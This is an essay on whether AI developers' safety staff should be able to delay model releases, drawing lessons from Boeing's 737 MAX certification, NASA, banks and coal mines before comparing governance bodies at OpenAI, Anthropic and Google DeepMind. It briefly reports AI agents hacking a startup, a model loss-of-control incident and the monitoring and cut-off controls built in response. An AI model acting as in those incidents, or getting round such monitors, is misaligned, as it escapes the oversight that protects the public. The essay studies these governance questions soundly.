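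To stop a release, safety staff need access to the model, test results and launch plan, and must be able to reach the board without asking permission. They also need a boss outside the product team and a budget that product managers can't cut, because managers who can't overrule a test can still deny it computing power. They need protection from dismissal and from less obvious punishments, such as a poor performance rating or a smaller share grant.

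Finally, a product should not be released until its safety tests are finished. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data.

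### Boeing's certifiers

US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify airliners, but the agency lets manufacturers do much of the work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such people and dealt with them directly. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

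There is a reasonable case for using insiders. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* points out that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers who know its aircraft far better. A regulator of AI developers would also be outnumbered by company engineers who know the products better.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Bad readings triggered it before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

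The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, described strong commercial pressure to avoid any change that would require pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each MAX if its pilots needed that training.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who certified aircraft for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many gave in, but even a few could matter if they worked on a safety-critical system.

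Information also failed to reach the regulator. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the committee, at least four of the certifying employees knew about the test, and none told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change.

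Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, said in an internal complaint that managers had also rejected a backup system for checking airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. He thought the system might have prevented the crashes, though nobody can be sure.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the Boeing 737 MAX, asked the company in 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He testified that when he said the military would stop in such a situation, the head of the programme replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Ethiopian investigators later blamed a production fault for the bad sensor reading in the second MAX crash. US investigators disagreed and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

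Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing defended MCAS to regulators by citing its success on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

Boeing's certifying employees had the formal right to withhold approval, which many AI safety researchers want. But they worked for the company whose aircraft they were judging, and no single person saw the whole danger. The threat of financial loss didn't protect passengers either. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the changes its managers had rejected would have cost.

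### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say over who could certify large airliners on its behalf, and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. The law also lets certifying employees speak directly to the FAA.

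The early results were poor. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of Boeing's certifying employees, and about a third reported problems such as pressure or a lack of independence. The sample is too small to compare with the 2016 survey, but it shows that the problem continued after the crashes.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had moved the certifying employees under different managers, which the panel thought had reduced opportunities for interference. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

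In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifying employee to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The certifier had already decided that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The law gave the FAA grounds to punish this, but the proposed fines equal less than half an hour of Boeing's revenue.

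As another safeguard besides the reform, the FAA had taken back the authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022. It tried to return this authority to Boeing in 2023. View from the Wing reports that a government inspector general found no objective basis for the attempt, which relied on only three inspections for the 787.

From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) said both had found comparable production quality, and it returned the work to Boeing from 20 July 2026. Eight months of comparison is much better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing knew it was being compared, so the result shows little about how its certifiers will cope with a late delivery when nobody is comparing their work with the FAA's.

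### The duty of Boeing's directors

Boeing's shareholders sued the company's directors over the crashes, claiming that the directors had failed in their duty to monitor the company's central dangers. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case, and it was also the basis for the lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith. They have to allege that directors made no real attempt to set up a monitoring system, or had one and deliberately ignored its warnings.

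In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the Boeing case to proceed. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, it found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly and had no system for bringing employees' safety complaints to directors. Managers decided when to tell the board about safety. The court also found that the board had failed to treat the first crash as a warning.

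The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. As part of the settlement, Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to whom the certifying employees could take concerns, but these changes came only after the deaths.

The ruling makes it more valuable for an AI developer's safety staff to have a right to be heard by the board. If they can put a written warning in front of directors, the directors can't later say they weren't told. But the duty doesn't require directors to agree with the warning. A board that listened to the testers, questioned the managers and then approved the launch would probably be safe from a lawsuit, even if the launch went badly.

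### Designs from other fields

NASA tried to give its engineers more independence after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of a wing that foam might have damaged, and managers didn't obtain them. The accident board found that the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, that would control the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them.

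NASA set up such an authority and soon reorganised it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. The new system was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted this and didn't appeal, and the flight went well.

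The two officials had a hearing but not a veto. Still, Griffin had to overrule them openly, and everyone knew the decision was his. NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights after Columbia, but this proves little, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

European data protection officers have less power over decisions but better job security. Under Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must involve the officer early, provide enough resources and let the officer report to top management. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The officer can't block a product, but if an assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead, and the regulator can forbid the plan.

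Organisations don't always respect these rights. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported on more than 17,000 survey responses from officers and organisations. Regulators found that some officers lacked resources, held a second job that conflicted with the role or had no regular access to top management.

There is better statistical evidence from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 large US bank groups on the strength of their risk management. The score included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst trading days. Over the whole period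 from 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also had smaller extreme losses on their shares.

Cautious banks may be more willing to hire a strong risk officer, so the officer might not be the only reason these banks did better. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

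Coal miners come closest to a true veto. The United Mine Workers' national contract lets a committee of miners inspect a mine and, if it finds an imminent danger, require the company to withdraw people from the area. The company can seek to remove a committee member who closes an area arbitrarily.

Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size. Union mines had 13% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 28% to 83% fewer deaths. They also reported more minor injuries, probably because their workers were more willing to report them. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. The study also can't separate the effect of the power to close an area from the effects of the union's training, inspections and protection against dismissal.

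Employees can also sit on the board. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares smaller German stock corporations founded before and after a change in the law in August 1994. The older companies had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while the newer ones didn't. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, and the study found no clear effect on profit. It didn't measure safety, but it weakens the fear that investors will stop funding a company's growth if employees get formal power.

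### OpenAI

OpenAI has two safety bodies with very different powers. One is the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of people inside the company. *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, lets company leadership appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's recommendation, so the group can't "filibuster", as the framework puts it. Leadership can get rid of a member who objects too often by waiting for the term to end.

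The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release until the company meets safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general now support that power, so executives can't simply overrule the committee. But the committee depends on executives for much of its information, and no public account describes it forcing a delay.

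OpenAI tightened its procedures with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. That is close to a default of no release. But the document says only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but lets the same leaders decide what is too high.

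OpenAI's controls on training are stronger than one might expect from its committees. After the July break-in, the company blocked some research until its computing environments met new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the work would stay blocked for as long as that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also expects staff to pause work if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

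The monitoring behind those alarms adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the control works without the research team's cooperation. After the September incident, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

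These rules have stopped real work, but no one can show that the committees have. They work partly because staff only have to answer a narrow question, which they can do quickly. Staff can't use an alarm to decide whether a filter that blocks 93% of attacks is good enough.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The decision looks like a success for safety staff, but it may show only that executives agreed with their researchers, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the advisory group recommended it or the board committee demanded it.

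It is also unclear who inside OpenAI now sees all the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody at Boeing combined the findings on MCAS, but if Jain can combine those at OpenAI, the change may do little harm.

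### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows its scaling policy. Co-founders Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan have held the job. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* reports that, under the current version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer give final approval to risk reports, which then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper, an officer who refused to approve a report could hold up the process.

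A co-founder in the job is unusually hard to punish because he has a vote on the Class F share, but his billions of dollars of stock and years of working with Dario Amodei also give him an unusual conflict of interest. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any rule protecting a future officer from dismissal. No public record shows an officer blocking a release.

The company can also change or drop the test that the officer applies, and the officer then can't enforce the old one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. It dropped that commitment in a 2024 revision, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without having finished the fourth-level definition. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company considered the 2023 version outdated.

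Anthropic's full board can overrule its safety and risk committee or change the committee's members. Nobody has reported the committee stopping a release, but it began work too recently for that to show much. Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's November training delay.

Safety staff at Anthropic also lack a visibly protected budget. The company said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week is weak evidence about the rest of the year, but staff can compare the published share with next year's figure. OpenAI's old promise of 20% never allowed such a comparison because the company didn't report its usage.

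Under its safety framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind sends models that reach a warning level to internal councils such as its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. Senior employees, including the chief operating officer and the co-founder Shane Legg, have led both. Google's management can overrule the councils, and Alphabet's founders control Google. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused DeepMind the more independent legal structure it had long sought.

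Neither council is publicly known to have stopped a model. In March 2025 Google made what it called an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public weeks before it published the model's safety document. Google may have finished its safety tests before it gave the public access, but outsiders had no way to check.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Known to have stopped a release? |
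|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Probably only that board, within its promises to two states | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently the company; no public rule found | The board, or a change of policy | No |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board | The full board | No |
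| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Google and Alphabet executives | No |

The last column probably understates what these bodies do. A committee may persuade managers to fix a model before anyone calls it a delay, and companies rarely publish such arguments. But employees can't be sure that a power exists until someone has used it. Mills reported that several people at frontier AI companies thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were, which suggests that these bodies haven't reassured those people.

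### Would a veto make companies too cautious?

A safety chief takes the blame if a model causes a disaster, but gets little credit for a successful launch. That gives them a reason to say no too often. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $2 billion and was worth it for society if it cut the chance of a $500 billion accident by more than 0.4 percentage points. A nervous safety chief might insist on the delay even if it cut the chance by only 0.1 points, spending $2 billion to prevent $500 million of expected damage.

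The company can deal with this by letting testers delay a release for one week on their own, but requiring them to convince the board's safety committee to get the other five. If the cost is spread evenly over the six weeks, one week costs about $330 million, and a cut in risk of just 0.07 points would justify it. The committee would also see how often the testers' earlier delays had uncovered a real problem.

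Toyota has long used a similar rule in its factories. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time. Workers can pull the cord freely because most pulls cause little delay. Model releases are much rarer and their problems take longer to understand, so an AI developer would need days instead of seconds to respond to a concern.

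A veto could also let everyone else stop worrying about safety. Product managers may decide that finding dangers is now the safety chief's job, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Heads of information security already face this problem. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, the US securities regulator sued the company's security chief personally in 2023, but not its chief executive. A judge threw out most of the case, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025.

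The remedy is to leave managers responsible for the product and require them to sign for any risk they accept. OpenAI's 2025 framework does part of this by naming the chief executive or a delegate as the person who accepts the remaining risk. A company could go further and notify the board within a day whenever it overrules safety staff, with the staff's objection attached. Directors who ignored several of these notices would find it much harder to defend themselves in a Caremark case.

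### If a rival doesn't wait

A veto may achieve little if a less careful company already sells a similar model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

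Those conditions are better than a manager telling the testers that "everyone else is doing it". But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and two companies with the same clause could each lower their standards in response to the other. Requiring someone outside management, such as the board's safety committee, to approve any lowering of standards would make that less likely.

The objection is also weaker against a delay than against a permanent veto. A company months ahead of its rivals can wait six weeks without losing its market to them. A company level with its rivals will lose customers, so its safety staff can expect more resistance and may have to save their delays for the worst dangers. If a law gave safety staff at every large developer the same right to a short delay, each company would still lose sales when its own staff used it, but none could gain a permanent advantage by denying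 its staff that right.
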